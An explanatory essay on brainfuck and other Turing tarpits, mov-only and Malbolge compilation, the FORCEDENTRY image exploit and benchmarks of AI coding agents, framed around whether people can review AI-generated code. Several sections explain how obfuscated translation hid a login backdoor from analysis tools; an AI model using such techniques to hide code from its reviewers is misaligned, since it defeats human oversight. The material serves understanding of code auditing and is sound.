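# Minimal Turing-complete languages and the human review of AI-generated code

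## Brainfuck, Turing completeness and Turing tarpits

Brainfuck is a programming language that Urban Müller released in 1993. It has eight commands, each a single punctuation mark. With enough memory and time, a brainfuck program can carry out any computation that a Python or C program can, but people find all but the shortest brainfuck programs close to unreadable. Computer scientists call such languages Turing tarpits. For decades, they interested few people besides theorists and hobbyists. They have practical relevance now that AI systems write code for people to review. A working program can exist in a notation that almost nobody can read, which raises the question of how much human review of AI-generated code is worth.

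### The machine and its eight commands

A brainfuck program works on a row of memory cells, usually called the tape. Each cell holds a whole number, as a rule between 0 and 255 (one byte), and starts at zero. A pointer marks one cell as the current one, at first the leftmost. Cristofani, in *Yet another brainfuck reference*, defines the commands in terms of that pointer:

| Command | Effect |
|---|---|
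| `>` | Move the pointer one cell to the right |
| `<` | Move the pointer one cell to the left |
| `+` | Add one to the current cell |
| `-` | Subtract one from the current cell |
| `,` | Read one byte of input into the current cell |
| `.` | Output the current cell as one byte |
| `[` | If the current cell is zero, jump past the matching `]` |
| `]` | If the current cell is not zero, jump back to just after the matching `[` |

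The two brackets make a loop. The computer repeats the commands between them until it reaches the closing bracket with the pointer on a zero. It treats any other character in the file as a comment and skips it.

Source code is the text of a program as its author writes it. A processor cannot run this text directly. A compiler is a program that translates source code into the processor's own instructions, which then run by themselves. An interpreter is a program that reads the source code and carries out each command when it reaches it. Müller's *Original brainfuck distribution* of 1993 contains one of each, and the interpreter fits on about a page of C. Brainfuck's rules take only a few minutes to learn. Practicing Ruby's *Exploring the depths of a Turing tarpit* describes the language as perhaps one of the hardest to use and one of the easiest to implement.

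### A program that adds two numbers

This program reads two numbers, adds them and outputs the sum:

```
,>,[<+>-]<.
```

The first comma reads a number into the first cell. The pointer moves right, and the second comma reads a number into the second cell. Then comes the loop: step left, add one, step right, subtract one. Each pass takes one from the second cell and puts one in the first, and the passes continue until the second cell is empty. The pointer then steps back to the first cell, and the full stop outputs what is there. With 2 and 3 as input, the tape goes through these states:

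| Commands | First cell | Second cell | Pointer on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | first |
| `,` (input 2) | 2 | 0 | first |
| `>` | 2 | 0 | second |
| `,` (input 3) | 2 | 3 | second |
| `[` (cell is 3: enter the loop) | 2 | 3 | second |
| `<+>-` then `]` (cell is 2: go round again) | 3 | 2 | second |
| `<+>-` then `]` (cell is 1: go round again) | 4 | 1 | second |
| `<+>-` then `]` (cell is 0: leave the loop) | 5 | 0 | second |
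| `<` | 5 | 0 | first |
| `.` (output 5) | 5 | 0 | first |

Müller included the same loop in a file of handy fragments, under the name ADD. The name fits only because the first cell already holds a nonzero number. If the first cell holds zero, the same code moves a number one cell to the left, and a reader would call it MOVE.

Someone who tries the program at a keyboard gets an odd result. A keyboard sends character codes: 50 for the digit 2 and 51 for the digit 3. The program adds those to 101, which is the code for the letter e, so typing 23 produces an "e" on the screen. The program is right if its input is a pair of raw numbers and wrong if its input is a pair of typed digits, and nothing in the eleven characters indicates which the programmer had in mind. (Forty-eight minus signs after the second comma repair it for typed digits, as long as the sum stays below ten.)

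### Turing completeness

A language is Turing-complete if, given unlimited memory, it can express every computation that a computer can perform. The name comes from the Turing machine, a mathematical model that Alan Turing published in 1936. The machine has an endless tape of cells, each holding a symbol, a head that reads one cell at a time, and a finite table of rules. For each combination of the machine's internal state and the symbol under the head, the table gives a symbol to write, a direction to move and the next state. Nobody has found a mechanical method of calculation that no Turing machine can carry out, so a language that can imitate every Turing machine is as expressive as a language can be.

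Frans Faase's web page *BF is Turing-complete* describes several ways to prove that a language is Turing-complete. One is to show how to translate any Turing machine into a program in that language. A shorter way, for brainfuck, is to write a single program that behaves like a universal Turing machine, which can imitate any other Turing machine when given a suitable description of it as input.

Cristofani wrote such a program, which simulates a universal machine with four states and six symbols that Yurii Rogozhin published in 1996. Each cell of Rogozhin's tape becomes one brainfuck cell, where a number from 0 to 5 represents the symbol. A gap of three cells marks the position of the head, and the last of the three holds the number of the state. On each pass through its main loop, the program combines the state and symbol into a single number between 0 and 23. Brainfuck can only test whether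 a cell is zero, so the program uses nested loops as a lookup table. It counts the number down through the loops, and the depth it reaches before hitting zero determines which symbol to write, which state comes next and which way the head moves.

Rogozhin's machine is universal because it simulates a Turing-complete class of tag systems, the string-rewriting systems that Emil Post invented. A tag system of this class deletes the first two symbols of a string, appends a new string that depends on the first symbol deleted, and repeats until a stop symbol comes up. Turing completeness does not guarantee speed. The smallest test case that Cristofani provides is a string of three symbols, and the tag system halts in the second round. Rogozhin's machine takes 518 steps to simulate this, and each step takes a long run of brainfuck commands.

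Brainfuck can also be proved Turing-complete by writing a compiler into it from a language already known to be Turing-complete. Cactus (2010), in *From Register Machines to Brainfuck, part 2*, calls this the most straightforward method and applies it to the language of register machines, which are simple computers that work on a fixed set of counters. The resulting compiler is also a usable tool that translates fairly conventional programs into brainfuck.

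All these arguments assume unlimited memory. Müller's readme file acknowledges this, saying that brainfuck can compute anything solvable if one ignores the size limits. The usual tape has 30,000 one-byte cells, so it can be in 256 to the power of 30,000 different states, a number with 72,248 digits. A machine with finitely many states, however many, is not Turing-complete. No laptop is either, so programmers apply the term to languages and treat the memory limit as a detail of the hardware. The limit matters again for Rice's theorem, which concerns what no procedure can decide about programs in general.

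To be Turing-complete, brainfuck needs either an unbounded number of cells or at least three cells that can hold unbounded numbers, according to Esolang's *brainfuck*, an article on a wiki for deliberately strange programming languages. The programs themselves can be short. People have written brainfuck interpreters in brainfuck, which take another brainfuck program as input, and *Yet another brainfuck reference* concludes that the language stays Turing-complete even with a cap of 423 commands per program. Someone could read all 423 commands of such an interpreter and still not know what it would compute, because that depends on the program it receives as input.

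### From Church and Turing to Müller

A Turing tarpit is a Turing-complete language with so few features that even simple programs are hard to write and read. The first two, according to Esolang's *Turing tarpit*, predate the electronic computer: the lambda calculus, a notation for functions that Alonzo Church published in 1936, and Turing's machine of the same year. Both men wanted to prove things about computation itself, including that some problems have no computable solution, and a system with few parts suits that purpose. In 1964 Corrado Böhm published P′′, a language of four instructions that he proved Turing-complete. Brainfuck is nearly P′′ with input and output added, though Esolang reports that nobody knows whether Müller knew of it.

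Separately from this theoretical work, Grace Hopper, who worked on the UNIVAC computer, pushed in the 1950s for programming languages that commercial users could read. From 1955 to 1959 she led the team that made FLOW-MATIC, a direct ancestor of COBOL. Named quantities and English-like keywords made programs easier for people to write and check, but did not expand what a programmer could express in principle, since Turing's machine already covered that. Theorists, meanwhile, lost interest in making universal machines ever smaller. According to Esolang, Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that the contest to do so was a tricky puzzle of essentially no serious mathematical interest.

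The term "Turing tar-pit" comes from a list of epigrams on programming that the computer scientist Alan Perlis published in 1982. He warned against it as a place where "everything is possible but nothing of interest is easy." He also compared the difference between a Turing machine and a modern computer to that between Hillary's ascent of Everest and a Hilton hotel on the summit.

Müller gave brainfuck only eight commands because he wanted to write the smallest possible compiler for his Amiga, a home computer. He was inspired by FALSE, a language whose compiler was 1,024 bytes, and he got his own down to 240. It does little more than replace each character with a fixed piece of machine code and fill in the jump distances for the brackets, and it doesn't check that the brackets match. His readme is mostly about the bytes he saved, and the difficulty of the language looks like a side effect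 that he enjoyed, although The Outline's *Brainfuck* ran under a headline about code "designed to hurt". Malbolge, a later language, was by contrast an attempt to make programming as hard as possible.

### Why people struggle to read it

In Python, a program that displays "Hello World!" is the word `print` followed by the phrase in quotation marks. The Outline sets this against a brainfuck version of 111 commands:

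```
++++++++++[>+++++++>++++++++++>+++>+<<<<-]
>++.>+.+++++++..+++.>++.<<+++++++++++++++.
>.+++.------.--------.>+.>.
```

The loop in the first line runs ten times and leaves 70, 100, 30 and 10 in four neighbouring cells. The program then adjusts these values to produce character codes. Adding 2 to 70 gives 72, the code for H, and adding 1 to 100 gives 101, the code for e. No letter of the output occurs in the source. Small edits also have distant effects. Deleting one plus sign from the group of seven inside the loop leaves 60 in the first cell instead of 70, and the program prints ">ello Morld!" because the H and the W both come from that cell. A reviewer who saw only the deleted character would have to redo the arithmetic of the entire program to predict the result.

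Brainfuck lacks the features that ordinary languages offer to prevent this. Its cells have positions but no names, so no label such as `total_price` tells a reader what a number is for. It has no types, the declarations that keep text apart from quantities, which is why the stray letter e appeared. It also has no procedures, which are named pieces of program that a reader can study once and recognise when they recur. Singer and Draper (2025), in *Let's Take Esoteric Programming Languages Seriously*, find the same gap in nearly all languages of this family, which provide primitive arithmetic and control flow but almost nothing for building programs out of parts.

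The lack of procedures is a serious problem because the basic operations are so weak. *Computational Life* (2024), a study of self-copying programs in a modified brainfuck, attributes the burden on human programmers to having only "add one" and "subtract one" as arithmetic. A program can transfer a cell's value only by counting the cell down to zero, which destroys the value. To copy a number, the program therefore counts the cell down while counting two other cells up, then counts one of those down to restore the original. Müller's fragment for this is nineteen characters long, and his program for finding prime numbers repeats it in many places where an ordinary language would use a single variable name.

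A plus sign adds one to the cell at the pointer, whose position depends on everything the program has done so far. In the addition program, a reader can track the pointer by counting, since each pass of the loop moves it left once and right once, back to where it began. But the loop `[>]` moves the pointer right until it meets a zero, so the distance depends on what the tape holds at that moment, which may depend on the input. After such a loop, a reader can't tell from the text alone which cell the next plus sign will change, and has to reconstruct the state of the tape for every input that matters. Cristofani's universal machine uses loops of this kind throughout.

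Brainfuck's definitions leave some behaviour unspecified. *Yet another brainfuck reference* lets implementations choose whether a cell at its maximum wraps round to its minimum. When the input has run out, a comma leaves the cell unchanged in some implementations and sets it to 0, 255 or -1 in others. Esolang therefore gives four versions of a program that copies its input to its output, one for each common convention. Müller's own two tools also behaved differently. His readme specifies 30,000 cells, but the interpreter in the same package stops with a range error when the pointer passes cell 100.

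Comments can make a Brainfuck program readable to a determined reader. Cristofani published the universal machine both with and without a commentary that draws the tape at each stage, and the annotated version can be followed from beginning to end. Cristofani also notes there that, of the 24 combinations of state and symbol, number 21 never arises from correct input, a fact used to shorten the code. Someone with only the bare version would see that one case was apparently missing but could not tell whether this was a bug or a deliberate shortcut. However, the computer skips comments, so they can be wrong without affecting how the program runs, and a reader who relies on them is trusting whoever wrote them.

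None of this is an obstacle for a computer, and some AI researchers now choose such languages for that reason. *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024) introduced a variant called BrainPhoque, which the paper describes as even less readable for people than brainfuck but better suited to random sampling. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026), a generator produces programs for a similar eight-command machine. The machine runs them within fixed limits on steps and memory, and their output becomes training data for AI.

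## What "capability" means for a language, a program and a running system

The argument from Turing tarpits to code review has three steps:

1. A Turing tarpit such as brainfuck can express any computation.
2. People cannot audit programs in a Turing tarpit. (To audit a program is to examine it and establish what it does and does not do.)
3. So any capability can exist in code that people cannot audit.

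The word "capability" appears only in the conclusion, and it has at least three meanings that are easy to confuse. The expressive power of a language is the range of programs that someone can write in it. Program capability is what a particular program computes. Authority is what the surrounding system lets a running program affect, such as files, networks or money.

The capabilities of a language, a program and a running system can differ widely. Brainfuck has as much expressive power as a language can have, but the eleven-character brainfuck program that adds two small numbers can do nothing else. When an ordinary interpreter runs it, the program has authority only to read from a keyboard and write to a screen.

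The argument starts from expressive power, but its conclusion is alarming mainly if it concerns authority, such as the ability of hidden code to empty a bank account. That conclusion requires showing that useful programs still work after translation into an unreadable form, and that they can still act on something outside themselves. They do still work, though translation has drawbacks. Whether they can act on anything outside themselves depends on the machine that runs them, and the choice of language does not determine this.

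### From C to brainfuck

Several people have written tools that translate C, a conventional programming language, into brainfuck. shinh's *ELVM Compiler Infrastructure* does this in two stages. A modified C compiler first turns the program into a simple intermediate language with six registers (fixed slots for numbers) and ten basic operations, such as add, load, store and jump. A second program then turns those operations into brainfuck.

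A miniature example gives the idea. Suppose a C program contains the line `total = total + tax;`. The translator has put `total` in the first cell and `tax` in the second, and it keeps the third cell free, at zero. With the pointer on the first cell, this brainfuck does the same job:

```
>[<+>>+<-]>[<+>-]<<
```

The first loop adds `tax` to both `total` and the spare cell, and the second moves the spare copy back to `tax`. If the cells start at 5, 2 and 0, they end at 7, 2 and 0. The translation doesn't depend on what `total` and `tax` mean, and neither name appears in the result.

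Memory is harder, because a C program can fetch item 5,000 of a list directly, whereas brainfuck's pointer moves one cell at a time. In *I made a professional-grade Brainfuck IDE*, Ahineya describes getting around this by dividing the tape into interleaved lanes, so that in each small group of cells one belongs to the registers, another to scratch work, and so on. One lane holds trails of ones that a loop can follow to move the pointer to the right cell. With this layout, Ahineya built a simulated processor out of about 900,000 brainfuck commands and then wrote a C compiler for it.

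shinh's main test program is a small interpreter for Lisp, another programming language. It runs correctly in brainfuck and in the project's other target languages, of which there are about 60. The C compiler is itself a C program, so it can go through the same translation and run in brainfuck too. Sakaev's *RISC-BF* takes a different route: an ordinary compiler translates C into machine code for RISC-V, a family of processors, and a script translates the machine code into brainfuck. Many other languages compile to RISC-V, so in principle this approach is not tied to C.

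The largest example is *BFDoom*, jasperdevs's May 2026 port of the 1993 video game Doom. The brainfuck file is about 518 MB. It shrinks to 30 MB under ordinary compression, according to *Doom Runs in Brainfuck Now* (2026), so most of it is repetition. The game is playable, but sound, menus and parts of the graphics engine are unfinished, so it is weaker evidence of faithful translation than shinh's tests.

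Translation preserves what a program computes only if the translator is correct. Ahineya's C compiler has a bug that corrupts memory once a program exceeds a certain size, and the code for reading Doom's data files was over the limit. shinh's intermediate language has no fractional numbers and no operations on single bits. Since brainfuck is Turing-complete, a better translator could fill these gaps in the tools.

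### Programs with a single instruction

Brainfuck needs an interpreter or compiler, but an ordinary processor's own instructions can also include a tarpit. The `mov` instruction on x86, the processor family in most desktop computers, copies a value from one place to another. It cannot compare two values or choose between two actions, but Dolan's *mov is Turing-complete* (2013) proves that `mov`, plus one jump from the end of the program back to the start, can simulate any Turing machine.

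The trick is to use values as memory addresses. To find out whether A and B are equal, a program writes 0 at address A, writes 1 at address B and then reads address A:

```
mov [A], 0
mov [B], 1
mov C, [A]
```

If A and B are the same address, the 1 has overwritten the 0 and C becomes 1. If they differ, C becomes 0. The program can then choose between two values by using C to pick an entry from a two-item table.

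Chris Domas turned Dolan's proof into a working C compiler, which he describes in *M/o/Vfuscator2*. The compiled programs have no branches, the jumps a normal program uses to skip code that doesn't apply, so the processor executes every instruction on every pass. Each block of code first checks whether it should take effect, and if not, it writes its results to a dummy copy of the data. Domas also built fractional arithmetic this way, in about 500,000 `mov` instructions. The project's first version took brainfuck as its input.

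In a later experiment, *A Crisis of Existential Import*, Domas went further and reduced C programs to one short loop of instructions that is identical for every program. The processor executes the same sequence of instructions for the encryption method AES as for the game Minesweeper, and the two programs differ only in a list of memory addresses that the loop works through. An auditor who read only the instructions could not tell them apart. Esolang describes the general principle that any machine can be recast as having a single instruction, with the variety moved into that instruction's arguments. The line between code, which people review, and data, which they often don't, therefore depends partly on how someone chose to write the program.

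### The price in size and time

Kirsch, Jonischkeit and colleagues, in *Combating Control Flow Linearization*, measured what Domas's compiler does to two ordinary tasks, finding all the prime numbers below 50 million and computing SHA-256, a standard digital fingerprint of a file:

| Program | Ordinary compiler | Only `mov` | Growth in time | Growth in size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primes | 0.88 s, 240 bytes | 289.47 s, 16,957 bytes | 329 times | 71 times |
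| SHA-256 | 0.02 s, 5,672 bytes | 60.57 s, 213,740 bytes | about 3,000 times | 38 times |

Removing the branches causes the smaller part of this slowdown. SHA-256 took 0.4 seconds with that change alone, but 8.09 seconds when the instructions were replaced with `mov` and the branches were kept. The sizes in the table also leave out most of the bulk, which comes from the large lookup tables these programs use for arithmetic. A complete login program grew from 5,400 bytes to almost 6 million.

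Some companies deliberately accept similar slowdowns and increases in program size to protect their software from copying. Some commercial tools translate the software's sensitive parts into instructions for an invented processor and bundle an interpreter for them. *XuanJia*, a 2026 paper on such a tool, compares it with two commercial products on five cryptographic programs and reports that the commercial products made the programs between 2,485 and 36,431 times slower and up to 234 times larger.

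How fast a brainfuck program runs depends heavily on the interpreter. In *Making a fast brainfuck interpreter*, highghlow (2026) timed one program on four implementations, and it took between 0.3 and 6.3 seconds. The gains come partly from recognising common loops. For example, the loop `[-]` counts a cell down to zero, and highghlow's interpreter replaces it with a single instruction that sets the cell to zero. Other tarpits are much slower. irori's *A C compiler in Unlambda* needs about 37 hours and more than 10 GB of memory to compile itself.

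How much this slowdown matters depends on the task. At 3,000 times the normal running time, a task that normally takes an hour takes 125 days, while one that takes a millisecond takes three seconds. A version of Doom made only of `mov` instructions draws one frame every seven hours, according to VICE's *This CPU Exploit Safe Version of Doom Runs at 00003 FPS*. It computes the same pictures as the original but is too slow to play. A short routine that checks whether someone has typed one particular password would still finish before anybody noticed a delay. The slowdown therefore makes many large or time-critical programs impractical, but does little to prevent small hidden ones.

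### Where authority comes from

Dolan's proof, as is usual for Turing completeness, deals "only with computation, ignoring input and output". A language can therefore be Turing-complete and have no means of affecting anything outside the program.

Brainfuck comes close to that. Its only contact with the outside is reading and writing single bytes, and it has no command to open a file or connect to a network. The host, meaning the interpreter and whatever system it runs on, determines what happens to the output. Suppose a brainfuck program outputs a line of text that is also a valid command for deleting a folder. If the host displays the text, the user sees an odd message, but if the host passes it to a program that carries out typed commands, the same brainfuck program causes the folder to be deleted.

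The Doom projects depend on their hosts in the same way. BFDoom's host program supplies the window, the key presses and the game's data. Ahineya set aside certain tape cells, and when the program changes them, the host draws on a screen or saves something to storage. Programs that do not need these extras also run in a regular interpreter with enough memory and large enough cells, but the others would only change numbers on a tape there.

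Domas's compiler lets `mov` programs call outside libraries, the collections of ready-made code through which programs normally reach the screen, files and network. One of his demonstrations is a game that uses a standard library to control the terminal. Such a program has the same authority as any other program its user starts. Brainfuck and `mov` have equal expressive power, and the same C program can be translated into either, but in their usual settings a `mov` program can do far more to the computer it runs on.

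A system can have authority without expressive power. A bank's web page with a single button that transfers an account's whole balance is far from Turing-complete, but it can do more harm than most brainfuck programs.

Limits on a program's authority, such as a sandbox (an environment that restricts what a program can reach), work only as well as the host does. Under brainfuck's rules, a program can access only its tape. However, Nayuki's *Optimizing brainfuck compiler* produces code that keeps the tape in a fixed-size block of memory and does not explicitly check that the pointer stays inside it. In a language like C, a pointer that runs off the end of such a block may reach other data in the same process, which would give the brainfuck program authority that nobody intended.

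### Accidental computers and the FORCEDENTRY exploit

Some systems can run arbitrary programs although their designers built them for other purposes. shinh's list of target languages includes TeX, which typesets documents, and sed, which edits text. The programming language TypeScript has an elaborate type system for catching mistakes before a program runs. Dimitri Mitropoulos spent a year making the type checker itself run Doom. This required 177 terabytes of type definitions, and the first frame took 12 days, as Willison (2025) reports in *TypeScript types can run DOOM*. In 2026, Artem Lytkin ran Doom using regular expressions, a notation for finding and replacing patterns in text. His version required nearly 14 million replacements and 180 seconds per frame, according to Tom's Hardware's *Daring coder gets Doom running with regular expressions*.

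These are stunts, and a type checker that runs Doom has no more authority than any other type checker. FORCEDENTRY was a real attack on a Saudi activist, built by NSO Group, a company that sells spyware to governments. Citizen Lab, a research group, captured a copy, and Beer and Groß (2021) of Google's Project Zero analysed it. The attack came as an image file in an iPhone message, and the recipient did not have to tap on anything.

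The file used JBIG2, an image format from the late 1990s for black-and-white scans. JBIG2 saves space by storing the shape of a letter once and drawing it wherever it occurs. When a copy differs slightly from the original scan, the file can also store the difference and combine it with the copy, dot by dot, using logical operations such as AND, which gives 1 only if both dots are 1, and XOR, which gives 1 if they differ. The format has no scripting language, so a file is a list of drawing commands that the software carries out in a single pass.

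Applying AND to two bits and then XORing the result with 1 gives NAND, from which engineers can build any logic circuit. The attackers wrote more than 70,000 drawing commands that together worked as a small computer, with registers and circuits for adding and comparing 64-bit numbers. They needed it to search the phone's memory and calculate locations there, which an attacker in a web browser would do with JavaScript. Beer and Groß call the small computer slower than JavaScript but "fundamentally computationally equivalent".

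By the strict definition, the attackers may have built a large fixed circuit and not a universal machine. A Turing-complete system has to be able to run forever, and a finite list of instructions without a jump always ends, which is why Dolan adds a jump to the `mov` program. A single pass through 70,000 drawing commands also ends, unless the commands make the software repeat them. This made no difference to the victim, because an attack needs only enough computation for its purpose, which is much less than universality.

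The logical operations were a normal part of JBIG2 and, on their own, could only have produced a strange picture. The attackers' authority came from a counting error in Apple's image software that let drawing commands read and change memory outside the picture. Even then, the attackers were inside a restricted process and needed a further step to get out. The first part of that step also ran on the makeshift computer.

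Someone reviewing every line of code entering that phone would not have looked at this file, because it was a picture. Checking incoming pictures for hidden circuits would hardly have been practical either. Apple fixed the bug on September 13, 2021. A week later, a new version of the phone's operating system moved all decoding of such images into a stricter sandbox, and in October an update to the older version reduced the number of image formats that messages could reach this way. The last two changes reduce what an image can do without anyone having to work out what it computes.

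### What the argument establishes

If "capability" means expressive power, the conclusion is that a language can be both universal and unreadable. Brainfuck is an example if people cannot audit it. But nothing follows from this about any particular program. The Brainfuck program `+++---` only adds three to a cell and then subtracts three.

If "capability" means authority, the conclusion does not follow. Unreadable code can move money only if something gives it access to money, and whoever runs the code can often check whether it has that access without reading it. FORCEDENTRY is a reason for caution, because Apple's software enforced different limits from the ones Apple intended.

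The argument is strongest for program capability. Any program that can be written in C has an equivalent that people struggle to read, though it may be too slow to be useful. Kirsch and colleagues translated a login program containing a backdoor, a fixed password that lets in anyone who knows it, and the translation kept the backdoor. An automatic analysis tool found it in the ordinary version in about five seconds. On the `mov` version, the tool stopped after 28 minutes without finding it, and a second attempt without the usual limits had found nothing after six hours.

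Kirsch and colleagues had written a program that recognises the patterns Domas's compiler leaves behind and restores the original branches. This took about 0.18 seconds, and the analysis tool then found the backdoor in 18 seconds. Anyone with the C source code could have read that instead and relied on the compiler to translate it correctly, as programmers routinely do instead of checking the machine code.

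In nearly all of these cases a readable program came first. People wrote Doom, SHA-256 and the login program in C, and a tool then produced the unreadable version. Compilation proves that capable, unreadable code can exist, but it doesn't provide a way to produce such code without a readable original.

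## How machines produce working programs in unreadable languages

A program is derived if a translator or a generator produced it from readable source, as happened with Doom and the login program. A generator is a program in an ordinary language that outputs source code in another language. A program is searched if a computer tried many candidates, tested what they did and kept the best, so it never had a readable original.

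AI systems can produce unreadable code by deriving it from a source or by searching for a program that passes a test. An auditor who can't read the code can ask for the source if the program was derived, but the most anyone can supply for a program found by search is the test it passed. In experiments from 2026, the most successful AI systems wrote generators to produce the code.

### Programs that come from a search

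Suppose someone wants a brainfuck program that adds two numbers and tests candidates on 2 + 3 and 4 + 1, entered as raw numbers. The adder `,>,[<+>-]<.` has eleven commands, and there are about 8.6 billion strings of that length. A search that starts with the shortest programs stops before reaching the adder, because the six-command program `+++++.` always outputs 5 and passes both tests. Adding 1 + 1 as a third test rules it out, but other wrong programs may pass all three.

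Exhaustive search is infeasible for longer programs. The 111-command "Hello World!" program is one of more than 10^100 strings of its length. Practical searches therefore score unfinished or faulty candidates and focus on the promising ones.

The best-known program from such a search is in Malbolge, a deliberately difficult language that Ben Olmstead released in 1998. Its interpreter determines what a character does by adding the character's code to its position in memory and taking the remainder after division by 94, so the letter b is a jump in the first position and an output command in the second. After executing a command, the interpreter replaces it with a different character from a fixed table, so a loop may do something else on its second pass. According to Esolang's *Malbolge*, the language is not Turing-complete because its definition limits memory to 59,049 cells. It therefore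 isn't strictly a Turing tarpit, though a later variant without the limit is Turing-complete.

The first published Malbolge program to print "Hello world" appeared two years after the language did, and its capitalization was wrong. Andrew Cooke found it with a beam search, which builds programs one step at a time. At each step, the search extends every candidate with each allowed command, scores the results and keeps only a fixed number of the best. Malbolge allows eight commands at each position, so there are more than 10^18 programs of 20 commands. A beam search that keeps 1,000 candidates would try at most 160,000 to reach that length. However, it may discard a beginning that would have led to a better program.

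*Code : Hacks and toys* describes a later plan to search in parallel for a short Malbolge program that prints a given text. The plan's author soon decided that the first approach would not work. Even when a beam search succeeds, its scoring rule explains only why the search kept a program, not what any particular character in it is for.

Malbolge programs can also be written by hand or translated from other programs. In a 2011 comment on pageman's question *is there any way to make programming in malbolge any easier*, Cooke recalled that someone had soon sent in a better solution worked out by hand. Hisashi Iizawa of Nagoya University later proposed translating programs into Malbolge mechanically to keep their workings secret. In *難読言語Malbolgeの逆コンパイル困難性に関する研究*, Kan (2010) tested this by building a decompiler, which translates in the opposite direction. It recovered equivalents of the original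 programs, so Kan judged the protection weak, although adding dummy code before and after the translated program might strengthen it. Researchers at Nagoya presented a compiler from part of C to Malbolge in *再帰呼び出しを持つC言語サブセットからMalbolgeヘのコンパイラ* (2017).

A program's language therefore doesn't show whether the program was derived or found by search. A decompiler like Kan's can undo a translation whose rules are known, but a program found by search has no earlier version to recover. Someone may still work out what such a program does.

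### Breeding brainfuck

Some esoteric languages are so difficult that people need AI to create example programs, according to Esolang's *Use of AI in esoteric languages*. Brainfuck is easier than Malbolge, but having just eight commands makes it convenient for experiments with automatic programming. Nyquist's *Brainfuck Intern* uses a genetic algorithm, which starts with random strings of commands, keeps those that score best and makes random changes to them. A program that runs without printing anything scores slightly better than one that doesn't run. A program that prints one character scores higher still, and one that prints exactly the target text scores highest.

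Kory Becker and Justin Gottschlich did something similar in *AI Programmer* (2017), with a language based on brainfuck. They wanted few commands because that leaves fewer combinations to search. Their system evolved programs that printed short phrases, added numbers and reversed text.

Daniel Abolafia and colleagues at Google replaced random changes with a neural network in *Neural Program Synthesis with Priority Queue Training* (2018). The network proposed brainfuck programs, the system ran and scored them, and the network trained on the best found so far before proposing more. When the researchers added a penalty for length, the system found programs short enough for people to read. The scoring rule can therefore favour programs that people have a chance of understanding.

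In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues produced programs without a target. They started with about 131,000 random 64-byte strings, then repeatedly joined two, ran the result as a program in their modified brainfuck, and separated the halves. A running program could overwrite itself or its neighbour. In about 40% of runs, self-copying strings appeared and spread through the population. The researchers had neither specified copying nor tested for it, so an auditor of one of these programs would have no source or test to consult.

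(Training a neural network is also a search, over weights instead of commands.)

### Language models without tools

A large language model can also write brainfuck directly, as it writes Python. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested how well this works with 80 short programming problems in each of five esoteric languages: brainfuck; Befunge-98, whose commands lie on a two-dimensional grid; Whitespace, which consists only of spaces, tabs and line breaks; Unlambda, which has functions but no variables; and Shakespeare, whose programs look like plays. The problems range from printing "Hello World" to classic algorithms. A program had to pass all six test cases to count as a solution.

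Two of the five models, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 xhigh ("xhigh" is a setting for how much the model reasons) and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved all 80 problems in Python. In brainfuck, with a description of the language but no tools, each solved two on the first attempt. The researchers then let the models revise each program up to five times after seeing the test inputs, the expected outputs and what the program had printed. GPT-5.4 xhigh solved five problems in total, or 6.2%, the best brainfuck result in the main tests, and Gemini solved four. All the problems solved in brainfuck were in the easiest of four groups.

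Most of the brainfuck programs were valid code. Typically, a model recognised the right algorithm but mistranslated it, for example by leaving the pointer one cell off. The models did worse in Whitespace, solving no problems because they kept producing visible characters even when told not to.

Brainfuck adds a lot of work to one of the easy problems, which is to read two whole numbers and print their sum. The test inputs include "5 7", "-3 10" and "999 1". One model's first attempt was `,>,[<+>-]<.`, the same adder that turns a typed 2 and 3 into the letter e. Given "5 7", that program reads the digit 5 and the space after it, adds their character codes and prints U. A correct program has to read each number digit by digit and handle minus signs and sums above 255, the largest number that fits in a cell.

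Sharma and Chopra attribute the low scores mainly to a lack of training data. On GitHub, a site where programmers share code, they counted 684,596 projects labelled as Python and 2,028 labelled as brainfuck. But brainfuck programs are also much harder to keep track of than Python programs, so we can't separate the two causes from the scores alone.

### Agents with tools

Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, gave the same 80 problems to coding agents, which are language models that can edit files and run programs. The study left out Unlambda because its interpreter was too slow. The agents could test their programs as often as they liked and submit up to three solutions per problem. Each submission was run on six hidden tests, and the agent saw the results but not the inputs or expected outputs. The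 agents could still use their files from earlier problems.

Problems solved, out of 80 in each language:

| Agent | Brainfuck | Befunge-98 | Whitespace | Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 xhigh | 79 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64 | 64 | 80 | 70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 64 | 80 | 56 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5 | 11 | 71 | 17 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 4 | 65 | 6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 4 | 5 | 25 | 2 |

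GPT-5.4 xhigh went from 6.2% to 98.8% in brainfuck, and Opus 4.6, which was not in the earlier study, reached 80%. Two repeat sessions for each agent and language gave nearly the same numbers. The same six models scored between 73% and 80% on SWE-Bench Verified, which uses real bug reports from Python projects, so ordinary coding tests would not have predicted such large differences between agents.

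The two strongest agents mostly stopped writing brainfuck by hand and instead wrote Python programs that generated it, although the instructions did not suggest this. Opus wrote the first three brainfuck solutions by hand, the longest of them 115 bytes. For the fourth problem, adding two numbers, it submitted a hand-written program of 1,884 bytes, which failed. It then wrote a small Python library for producing brainfuck and used it to generate a program of 24,500 bytes, which passed all six tests. It kept using the library on later problems.

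### How a generator works

The library's main job is to keep track of the pointer. A much smaller version, which uses the same idea, fits in a few lines of Python:

```python
total, tax, spare = 0, 1, 2    # which cell holds what
position, program = 0, ""

def at(cell, commands):
    global position, program
    step = cell - position
    program += ">" * step + "<" * -step + commands
    position = cell

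at(tax, "[")       # while tax is not zero:
at(total, "+")     #   add one to total
at(spare, "+")     #   add one to spare
at(tax, "-]")      #   take one from tax
at(spare, "[")     # while spare is not zero:
at(tax, "+")       #   give one back to tax
at(spare, "-]")    #   take one from spare
at(total, "")      # finish on total
print(program)
```

The function `at` works out how far the pointer has to move, writes that many arrows and then adds the commands. In Python, repeating a character a negative number of times gives nothing, so each move uses only one kind of arrow. The output is `>[<+>>+<-]>[<+>-]<<`, the same brainfuck as the earlier translation of the C statement `total = total + tax;`.

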